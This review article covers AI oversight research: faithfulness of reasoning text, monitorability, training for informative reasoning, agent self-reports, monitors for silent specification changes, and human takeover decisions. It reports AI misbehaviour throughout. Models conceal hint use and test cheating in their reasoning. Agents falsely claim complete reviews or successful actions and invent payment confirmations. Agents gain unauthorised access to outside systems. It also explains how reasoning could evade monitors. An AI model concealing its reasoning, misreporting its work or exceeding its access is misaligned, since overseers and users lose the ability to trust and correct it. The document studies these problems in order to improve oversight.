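An early warning came in April 2025 from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. They confirmed that the hints influenced the answers, then checked whether the reasoning text mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. With more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

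An overseer therefore learns little when the reasoning text doesn't mention something. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, then finds no mention of one in its reasoning. If the model mentions a quarter of the hints it uses and never mentions one it didn't use, the probability that it used one falls only to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.5), or 43%.

Anthropic then trained an earlier version of the model on difficult maths and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also disclose its use of hints more often. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of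 the time.

Anthropic points out that these tasks were not hard enough to require written reasoning. Following a hint takes no intermediate steps, however hard the question is, so the test provides little evidence about decisions like the one about the infusion sets. For the same reason, the lower rate of disclosure on harder questions is only weak evidence against the idea that the real reasons appear in the text when a task is hard.

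Later results were more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read the reasoning text did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It rated leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning text, which suggested they would also struggle to hide things in it.

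### Why the text may become less informative

By the end of 2026, the outlook for overseeing models through their reasoning text was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their reasoning text contains, both of which could weaken oversight.

The first ability improves with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Researchers measure that progress by perplexity, which is roughly how many words are likely candidates when the model predicts the next one. Models with lower perplexity could do more without writing anything down, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning can increase the second ability, as can training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both abilities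 imperfect indicators but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers can't avoid the problem just by dropping one bad practice, because lower perplexity is the aim of pretraining.

The architecture of OpenAI's Astra model had already caused alarm in September, when *The Information* reported that it used "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more computation before it has to write something down. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean it still has to write out much of its reasoning.

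Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, suggest that a modest increase in depth is not very reassuring. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Better pretraining may explain some of that increase. In May, AISI used 25 expert interviews to map how oversight could degrade. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

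If planning deliveries is comparable to school maths, a model like Astra could probably share out the infusion sets without writing notes. It might still write notes, and they might be accurate, but the nurse could no longer argue that the agent must have needed them.

### Rewarding text for information about the answer

If models no longer need to put their reasons into words, developers could train them to do so anyway. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning text for carrying information about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

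$$I(O;Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

Here X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning text and O is the output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

Suppose the hospital's agent, given the same prompt many times, sends supplies to Ward 3 first in half of the runs and to Ward 5 first in the other half. Without the reasoning text, an overseer's uncertainty about the agent's choice is 1 bit. If the agent first writes either "Ward 3 runs out soonest" or "Ward 5 has the sickest patients", and then chooses the ward it named 90% of the time, reading the text reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The text therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the choice. If the agent always writes "I will consider every ward's needs", the text carries no information about the choice.

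To turn this into a reward, the model produces n pairs of text and output for the same prompt. It then calculates how likely each output would have been after each of the n texts. The reward for pair i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where p_ik is the probability that the model gives to output i after text k, so that p_ii is its probability after its own text, and L_i is the length of output i. Take four texts, two about Ward 3 and two about Ward 5, and count the output as one word. "Ward 3 first" has a probability of 0.9 after its own text and 0.5 on average over all four. With logarithms to base 2, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. If the text was about Ward 3 but the agent chose Ward 5, the reward is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. Since these cases occur 90% and 10% of the time, the average is 0.53, the mutual information from before.

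The method uses the model's own probabilities as the score, so it needs no monitor. This matters because a model trained to satisfy a particular monitor may learn to keep its bad behaviour and write about it less clearly. The method also doesn't require anyone to label bad behaviour in advance, which would be impossible for kinds nobody has thought of.

Yang and colleagues similarly rewarded their explainer for making a separate language model more confident of the true decision. Here the same model writes and reads the text, which adds the risk that it will develop a private code. It could use "Ward 3 runs out soonest" to mean Ward 5, and the mutual information would be just as high.

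Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how much the model may change what follows a given text. They measure the change by the χ² divergence between the new and old probabilities of each output o after that text:

$$D_{\chi^2} = \sum_o \frac{p_{\text{new}}(o)^2}{p_{\text{old}}(o)} - 1$$

If the sentence about Ward 3 used to lead to Ward 3 in 90% of cases and now does so in 85%, the divergence is 0.03. If its meaning is reversed, so that it leads to Ward 5 in 90% of cases, the divergence is 7.1. The main experiments used limits between 0.4 and 1.

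Finally, the reward stops rising once a text is in the most informative quarter of its group, so training concentrates on the rest. Overseers benefit more when training fixes vague reasoning than when it improves reasoning that is already clear.

### Three models with degraded reasoning

The researchers first tested whether the method could repair reasoning text that earlier training had made less useful. In one case, they had trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to keep its reasoning short. A language model graded how complete and understandable the reasoning was from 0 to 4, and the earlier training had lowered the average on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions it recovered 42% and 24%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the method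 recovers "most or all" of the loss. Simply rewarding longer text also worked quite well here.

The other two models had learned to conceal bad behaviour. One had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to write programs that passed visible tests but often failed hidden ones. The second, a customer-service model, had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and to be less open about it in its reasoning.

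| Model | Misbehaved | Caught by the monitor | Misbehaved unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer service, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer service, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

*Second figure: share of the misbehaviour in the first column. The last column follows from the other two. The customer-service figures cover only conversations about defective products.*

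Rewarding the coding model for longer text instead raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. The limit on divergence also helped, since removing it raised the share of honest attempts that the monitor flagged from 3.9% to 20.1%. Without the limit, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but by these figures about three in four of its alarms would have been false. The customer-service model, however, stopped denying defects altogether when the researchers removed the limit.

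Most of the improvement in the table comes from better behaviour, although behaviour isn't part of the reward. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways for a text to become more informative. In "revelation", the model does the same thing as before, but its text now shows it. In "replacement", the model switches to a different way of reasoning that leads to different behaviour. To find out which had happened, they had one version of the coding model write code from another version's reasoning text. Given the new text, even the old version wrote correct programs, while retraining the part that turns text into code made little difference. This is much better evidence that the text matters than the models' stated reasons alone.

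Replacement may have been unusually easy for these models because the researchers had taught ordinary models to misbehave. A model with no readily available honest alternative might improve only by revelation, if at all.

One easy way to earn the reward is to state the answer in the reasoning, and some of Yang and colleagues' explanations did this. The researchers removed such statements and found that monitoring worked almost as well. They also applied the method to a model whose reasoning had not been degraded. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be unsafe. Its score rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

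According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the earlier paper that introduced this reward, high mutual information is necessary for successful monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract the information or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would last through further training. Scoring alternative outputs takes a lot of computation when an agent acts over many steps, as the hospital's agent does.

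### Reading internal activity

Overseers could also examine the network's internal activity instead of the text. Anwar and colleagues trained a probe, like those in Mendi and Bent's study, to predict unsafe answers from activity partway through the reasoning. On the same benchmark, it scored 71.4% before the new training and 80.2% after it, better than the monitor that read the text. But a probe only answers the question it was trained on, and a nurse who wants to know why Ward 3 came first needs an explanation closer to a sentence.

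Anthropic's researchers are working on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that this is becoming practical, although a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A translation is also an external explanation and, like any other, could be fluent but wrong. Researchers could check it by altering the activity that supposedly represents "Ward 3 runs out soonest" and seeing whether the agent changes its decision.

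### Reasons as evidence after an incident

Readable reasoning also matters to lawyers. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. They point to a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

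The law often treats the same act differently depending on what the person knew or intended. If the hospital's agent leaves Ward 5 without insulin, it matters whether the agent misread the stock list, followed a bad instruction or ignored a warning. Logs of its actions may look the same in all three cases. Even if courts compensated the patients by holding the hospital or the developer liable whatever the agent's reasons were, an investigator would still need those reasons to decide which of the two was at fault and what to change.

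Overseers can review an agent's reasoning after an incident only if someone has kept it. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must preserve.

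## Coding and office agents reporting on their own work

After a long job, most users read only the agent's closing report, a few paragraphs on what it did and found, and not its reasoning text or log. The hospital's LLM agent might end its shift with "I checked the stock on all eight wards and supplied Ward 3 first because it was running out soonest." The agent's reason for supplying Ward 3 first is as hard to verify as any other self-explanation. It is much easier to verify that the agent checked all eight wards, because the log lists every stock record it opened. If it opened only five, the report is false, regardless of why the agent wrote it.

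### Reviews of unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for twelve models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They wrote five review tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a check of a cloud configuration, a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team based on 519 documents. The files for each task fit within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so no agent had to skip any. The instructions also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

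A program then searched the logs and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. For these runs, an LLM judged whether the report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
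|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 80% |

In the last column, both omissions and false claims count as misleading, and the figures range from 59% to 96% across the twelve models. Because incomplete reviews were so common, 622 of the 1,140 reports (55%) would have misled their reader about how much the agent had read.

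Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no response. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read every file. These figures pool all five tasks, so part of the difference may arise because agents overclaimed more often on tasks whose defects were harder to spot. But reading clearly mattered, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew to look further.

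These rates come from long, tedious reviews. The researchers enlarged the tasks and scattered the evidence partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent asked to check three files would probably report more accurately.

In a further experiment with six of the models, agents had to either work alone or pass parts of the review to subagents, helper agents that the main agent directs. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. But a user may care more about the share of all reports that were misleading, which fell from 46% to 30.5%.

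The researchers suspect that training rewards reports for looking complete, since a grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether a convincing summary describes finished work. OpenAI had tried to train an earlier model, o3, not to make false claims by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for reporting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

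A list of opened files shows whether an agent read a file, but it won't expose every false claim about how the agent checked it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, some runs approved it, restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

### Success that the database does not confirm

When an agent changes something, such as a booking, a program can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used such checks to study false success, in which an agent reports it has completed a task but the database shows it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists.

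In simulated customer service, agents falsely reported success on between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of the tasks they failed. In its reasoning text, Qwen often generated reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with shopping, music and other personal apps, the rate among failed tasks was 67% to 89% for four older models. Most of the customer-service tasks succeeded, so agents falsely reported success in 616 of the 9,876 conversations, or about 6%. The AppWorld figures exclude agents that stopped without reporting a result and agents designed to report success every time.

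Companies often use a second LLM to judge whether an agent has done its job. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service conversations, scoring each by the probability that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Regardless of the outcome, three judges rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than conversations in which the agent admitted failure. Advani concludes that judges treat confident wording as evidence.

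This can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tool output, the best judge still scored only 0.605. In AppWorld, where the agents write no closing message, no judge did better than 0.54. Advani thinks the judges there took a long series of actions as a sign of progress. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may well do better.

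A simple classifier based on word statistics worked better than the judges. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms, and like the judges, it depends on surface patterns. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of the classifier and the judges changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

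False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% (15 of 442) in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. For instance, a customer who still has no signal can immediately contradict an agent that claims to have restored the connection. Such checking would be an easy remedy if it caused the low rate, but Advani does not claim that it did. The rate itself is fairly certain, but there is no second set of tasks with the same arrangement to test whether checking explains it, and telecom differs from the other tasks in other ways too. Its failed calls may, for example, end more often in a transfer to a human, which Advani's labels count as an honest failure.

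### Misreports in offices and in users' complaints

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found similar cases when the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on office work. One agent clicked "Pay" on a flight-booking page and said it could see a message confirming payment, though no such message had appeared in its tools' output. It then claimed to see the reservation, entered both flights in the user's calendar as confirmed and reported that the booking was complete. Someone who checked only the calendar would have found support for the report, because the agent had added the flights there based on its own false claim.

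Another agent told a customer about the internal risk flags on her account, then reported that it had handled the refund request without revealing them. A third emailed a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, though it had noted earlier in its reasoning that it would not be able to attach the file. An LLM judge did catch this error, perhaps because it had to assess this requirement specifically and could see that the email command contained no attachment. Baek and colleagues don't report how often agents made such claims or how many the judge missed.

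Coding agents also report inaccurately on their own work in real use. Smyth and colleagues cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which examined 20,574 real coding sessions. Such reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes it found.

Ordinary users complain about misreports too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 failures that users described on Reddit into 23 categories. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent reported actions it never took. Including false statements about files, tools and sources raises the share to 17.3%. The most common single category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress.

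Mittal and colleagues warn that these shares do not measure how often failures happen. When they described the categories to 73 experienced users, the number who had experienced each one was almost uncorrelated with how often it came up on Reddit (the correlation was 0.03). Users also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. People can complain about a false report only after discovering that it is false, like the user who later found that one of 15 supposedly updated files had not changed. An agent that never gets stuck but often misreports its work might therefore attract few complaints.

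### Tying a finding to lines of code

One remedy is to require evidence for each statement about the agent's work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a second model, the monitor, looks for decisions the user should know about. It must cite the lines of code or log entries that show each decision, and a program checks that the cited material was in the monitor's input.

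They illustrate the need for this with an agent that silently changes how an evaluation counts correct answers. Suppose the specification for a quiz-grading program requires an exact match with the reference answer, but the agent writes a program that accepts any answer with a similar enough meaning. Of 100 answers, 60 match exactly and another 18 are only similar. Some of those 18 are correct answers worded differently, but the program may also accept "1995" when the reference is "1994". The agent reports, "Accuracy is 78%, and all tests pass." Both statements are true of the program it wrote, so checking each one separately would find nothing wrong. But a reader who knows the specification will take 78% to mean exact matches, when the correct figure is 60%.

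To help the monitor find such changes, Sun and colleagues turn the code into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph:

1. Cut the code into small pieces, such as single statements, and store each with its file name and line number.
2. Group the pieces into behaviours, each with a condition, an operation and a result. In the quiz program, the operation computes the similarity of two answers, the condition is that it exceeds 0.8, and the result is one point.
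3. Group the behaviours by the function they belong to.
4. Link two functions if one calls the other or passes data to it. The grading function, for example, passes its points to the function that calculates accuracy.

In a log, each piece is either a tool call with its result or a paragraph from the agent's messages. A behaviour consists of the user's demand, the agent's actions and its response. Each group is a task.

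An ordinary program does all of this by fixed rules. Because no LLM summarises the code, none can describe how the grading function should work rather than how it does, as some agents did when they restated the faulty proof. The program then ranks the files by how closely they match the specification, and the monitor, which is an LLM, chooses which to read. It sees the relevant functions along with their direct neighbours, the original code and the matching passage of the specification. In the quiz example, "exact match" would appear beside the line that tests for similarity. The monitor still has to recognise that the two conflict and that the difference matters.

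### Three tests for monitors

AgentMonBench, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues built for such monitors, has three parts with 100 cases each.

For each program in SilentSwap, the researchers made five changes that contradict its specification. The program's existing tests had to still pass after each change, and a new test had to pass before the change and fail after it. Tests for the quiz program that try only an identical answer and a completely different one would pass under both grading rules, but a test with "the year 1994" would pass under only one.

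SpecGAP instead removes requirements from the specification, 484 in total. The monitor has to detect that the program makes a choice the user never made, such as how to score unanswered questions. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent did. The monitor is given only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

Sun and colleagues tested eight monitors with the graph and with the original code or log. These are the results for five of them:

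| Monitor | Located the changed code | Described the changes | Identified the disputed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

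*Scores from 0 to 1, without → with the graph. The first two columns are from SilentSwap and the third from FeedbackTrace.*

The graph helped monitors find the right lines much more than it helped them understand what had changed. A monitor could point to the similarity test in the quiz program and still not see that it changes what the 78% means. With the graph instead of the plain log, GPT-5.6 Terra cited slightly weaker evidence for the disputed decisions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified slightly fewer of the missing requirements.

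Sun and colleagues examined the remaining failures of three monitors and found that the monitor already had the relevant evidence in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures in SpecGAP and SilentSwap, and in all of those in FeedbackTrace. Better retrieval would not have helped in these cases, but more reasoning might have. The researchers ran six of the eight monitors with reasoning switched off and the other two on a low setting, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

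The monitors' instructions also stated that each SilentSwap program contained exactly five changes and each FeedbackTrace session a decision worth raising. In a separate test, half of the cases contained nothing to report. The graph improved detection there in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. On real sessions, it raised GLM-5.3's detection rate from 46% to 54% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 36% to 16%. If one session in ten contained a decision worth raising, 27% of the model's alarms would be justified, up from 12%. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna detected 94% of the decisions but also raised an alarm in 84% of the sessions that didn't need one, so a user would soon stop reading its warnings.

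FeedbackTrace relies on users' objections, so it contains only decisions that somebody noticed. Given Mittal and colleagues' findings on severe failures, it may be missing some of the most important decisions.

### A better report, and the reason behind a decision

Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that Codex reviewed its own work before reporting. They ran each of five research tasks once with the review and once without it. In one task, Codex had to check that a program could reach an outside service. The check passed because the program reused a stored response, and without the review Codex reported a successful test. With the review, it said that it had made no live request and had not verified the connection. In another task, Codex with the review found that eight of the 80 examples added to a classifier's training data were altered copies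 of test examples, and it no longer recommended the version with the best score.

The review improved the report in all five cases. But it also included checklists and automatic prompts to look for problems, which the researchers did not test without the graph. Codex might have found the stored response just because the checklists or prompts made it look.

Evidence of this kind can correct a false report of what an agent did, but is less useful for correcting a false account of why. Suppose the agent that wrote the quiz program says it gave up exact matching because stray spaces caused correct answers to fail. The log can show this is false if no answer ever failed for that reason. If some did, the explanation is possible, but the agent may still have changed the rule because doing so raised accuracy from 60% to 78%.

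A developer who wants the agent to stop changing grading rules needs to know why it made this change, though a user who wants exact matching back does not. To find out, the developer would have to experiment, for instance by removing the stray spaces and running the agent many times to see whether it still makes the change.

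## People deciding when to override an agent

A person can understand an agent well and still step in too late, too often or not at all. Stepping in also takes time away from other work. A nurse who takes over the hospital's delivery robot leaves her patients for a few minutes, and she may steer it no better than the robot would have.

### When a takeover is worth its cost

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) formalize the decision of when to override an agent in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of RL, in which an agent in some situation takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. They add a person with their own policy, who can "terminate" the agent at any moment and act in its place for h steps at a cost c. The aim is to maximize total reward after these costs.

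They leave the best rule for taking over to future research, but it is easy to state for someone who can take over only now or never. She should do so in situation s if

$$V_{\text{human}}(s) - V_{\text{agent}}(s) > c$$

where V_agent is the expected future reward if the agent carries on, and V_human is the expected future reward if she acts for h steps and the agent then resumes.

Suppose taking over the delivery robot takes the nurse two minutes. If the robot is about to get stuck in a crowd, steering it prevents a four-minute delay; otherwise, it saves nothing. She should take over if she thinks the probability of a crowd is above 2/4, or 50%. But if the robot is carrying insulin and she counts the delay as equivalent to 40 minutes, the threshold drops to 2/40, or 5%. If an explanation lowers her estimate from 60% to 10%, she should leave the robot alone when it is carrying clean sheets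 but still take over when it is carrying insulin.

An explanation can prevent both needless and missed takeovers only if it shows where the agent's decisions have bad consequences. A description of what the agent usually does may not show this. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that sometimes changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. A passenger doesn't need to take over when this happens, even if it happens often.

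Their explanations are video clips, not text. People watch them before they start supervising, because there may be no time to explain each situation as it arises. To choose the clips, the researchers train a simple model to imitate the agent from a set of clips and test it on n other situations:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here a_i is the agent's action in situation s_i, and P is the probability the imitator assigned to it. A search algorithm then looks for the set with the highest score.

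In the test, a simulated car drove well in three lanes of a highway but only accelerated or only braked in the leftmost lane. The 160 participants each watched five high-scoring or five low-scoring episodes. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Five pairs had a right answer, and people who had seen the high-scoring episodes did better on them (p = 0.02).

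This shows that well-chosen clips can help people recognise where an agent is weak. It doesn't test the trade-off in the model, because participants had to take over in exactly one scene per pair and faced no penalty for doing so. The study also had no group without clips. The score rewards predicting the agent in common situations whether or not they matter, as the empty-road example illustrates. The researchers proposed two other scores but haven't yet tried them on this task.

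### Plans that read well

LLM agents can show people a written plan before acting. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed.

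Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed plans and 81% to 97% trusted the sound ones, so trust was almost unrelated to the plans' quality.

The clearest case of undue trust was a request for two currency exchanges. The plan mentioned both but put them in a single step. The agent took exactly one action per step, so unless someone edited the plan, it left out one exchange and the attempt failed. Yet 80% to 89% of participants had trusted the plan, and in the group that could only watch, 52% still trusted the result afterwards. A reader who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. To spot the flaw, participants needed to know the one-action rule, which the tutorial had explained but the plan did not mention.

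He and colleagues count any trust in a flawed plan as a mistake, which is too harsh, because the flawed plan for the credit card bill still led to a correct result in 78% of fully automatic attempts. Conversely, they count people who trusted the sound plan for a trip to Japan as right, even though that plan led to a correct result in only 6% of such attempts. The agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

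Editing plans helped with some tasks and hurt with others. It raised the success rate for the currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%. But when participants could edit a sound plan for setting alarms, success with automatic execution fell from 95% to 75%, which means there were many needless takeovers. Checking individual actions worked better for the trip, raising success from 6% to 23%, and at that stage the user could compare an actual itinerary with the dates and places in the request. Still, neither kind of involvement significantly changed the average over all six tasks.

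### A talkative robot

*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Shrutika and colleagues, December 2024) varied how much a robot talked. Sixteen people played *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup against the clock, with a simulated robot controlled by an LLM. One version of the robot said nothing, one replied only when asked, one suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, and one gave instructions for every subtask. Each person played a one-minute round with each version in each of three kitchens, for a total of 192 rounds.

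The researchers expected more talk to increase both trust and performance. Trust rose with the amount of talk, but the best-scoring robot differed by kitchen. The robot that only replied when asked did best in the easy kitchen, the most talkative one in the medium kitchen, and the one that made occasional suggestions in the hard kitchen. Players in the hard kitchen complained that the robot wasn't as clever as they were, and its frequent suggestions gave them more to think about.

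The exact scores are doubtful, because the paper says the robot that replied when asked averaged 83.6 points in the easy kitchen in one passage and close to 40 in another. The game also paused while players discussed strategy with the robot, so talking took up less time than it would in a real kitchen. Most of the messages were instructions rather than reasons, and the researchers didn't record whether players rejected the bad ones. The study is mainly useful as a warning that people may trust an agent more because it talks more, even when the talk doesn't help them.

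### Watching a spreadsheet take shape

If people check actions better than plans, it may help to pause the agent after each important action. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent that does this. It stops after it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It then shows what it did and why, along with the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or try an alternative while keeping the original.

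Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version of the agent that did everything at once and then summarised it. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the other version, and completed 53% of the required subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the other version. The researchers don't report either difference as significant. But participants explained the agent's work in significantly more detail after using PISTA, and their corrections were about half as long.

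Based on participants' accounts, Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors they would have missed by reviewing only the finished spreadsheet. One participant said the step-by-step explanations drew attention to a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. Several said the same of a list of assumptions that PISTA showed before it started. These accounts are believable, since people don't check for decisions they don't know about. But participants can't be sure what they would have found in the finished spreadsheet, and the measured gain is roughly one extra problem in every three sessions, a count that includes problems the tool pointed out.

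The pauses could even lead people to check less over time. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". They considered this a big advantage, but it is one only if the agent is reliable enough to justify the extra trust.

### What developers read and what they skip

People who supervise agents every day are less patient than participants in an experiment. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning text, and the rest only skimmed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. The developers did read the plan, the test results and the summary of changes, and they often glanced through the code.

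Developers read more of an agent's work when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that other teams would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. They also gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Agents now work for much longer, which makes it riskier to check their work only at the end.

Some of their shortcuts are risky even for small tasks. They treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, although agents may not follow their plans and often misreport their work. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also trusted agents most in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to check the work. One had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

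But skipping is partly reasonable, because intervening takes a lot of work. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Others said they had to review the code again after every fix. In the model by Menkes and colleagues, this effort corresponds to a high c, which makes fewer takeovers worthwhile.

People's ability to take over may also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who must approve request after request stop paying attention, and that people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. Menkes and colleagues treat the person's policy as fixed. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, that policy gets worse the longer the agent does the work, and the benefit of a takeover shrinks. Mitchell and colleagues' article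 is a position paper that relies heavily on older automation research, and they describe the evidence on AI agents as still emerging.

### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how well programmers catch errors that tests don't. Each of 36 participants completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the available tests, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

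In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required tests, but they often chose the wrong check. One program added up a member's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognised it in 30. So they usually understood the evidence once they had it, and the harder part was knowing what to look for.

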